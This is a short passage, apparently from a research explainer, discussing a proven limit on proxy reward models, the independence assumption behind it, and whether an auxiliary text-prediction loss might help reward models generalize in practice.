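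The limit holds however researchers train the proxy, but an auxiliary loss might still help in practice. The proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models do generalize to new answers, and text prediction is supposed to help them do so. Aouad and colleagues didn't test such a loss, and they reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy. For current language models, there still seems to be no comparison under reinforcement learning between reward models that differ only in the text-prediction loss.
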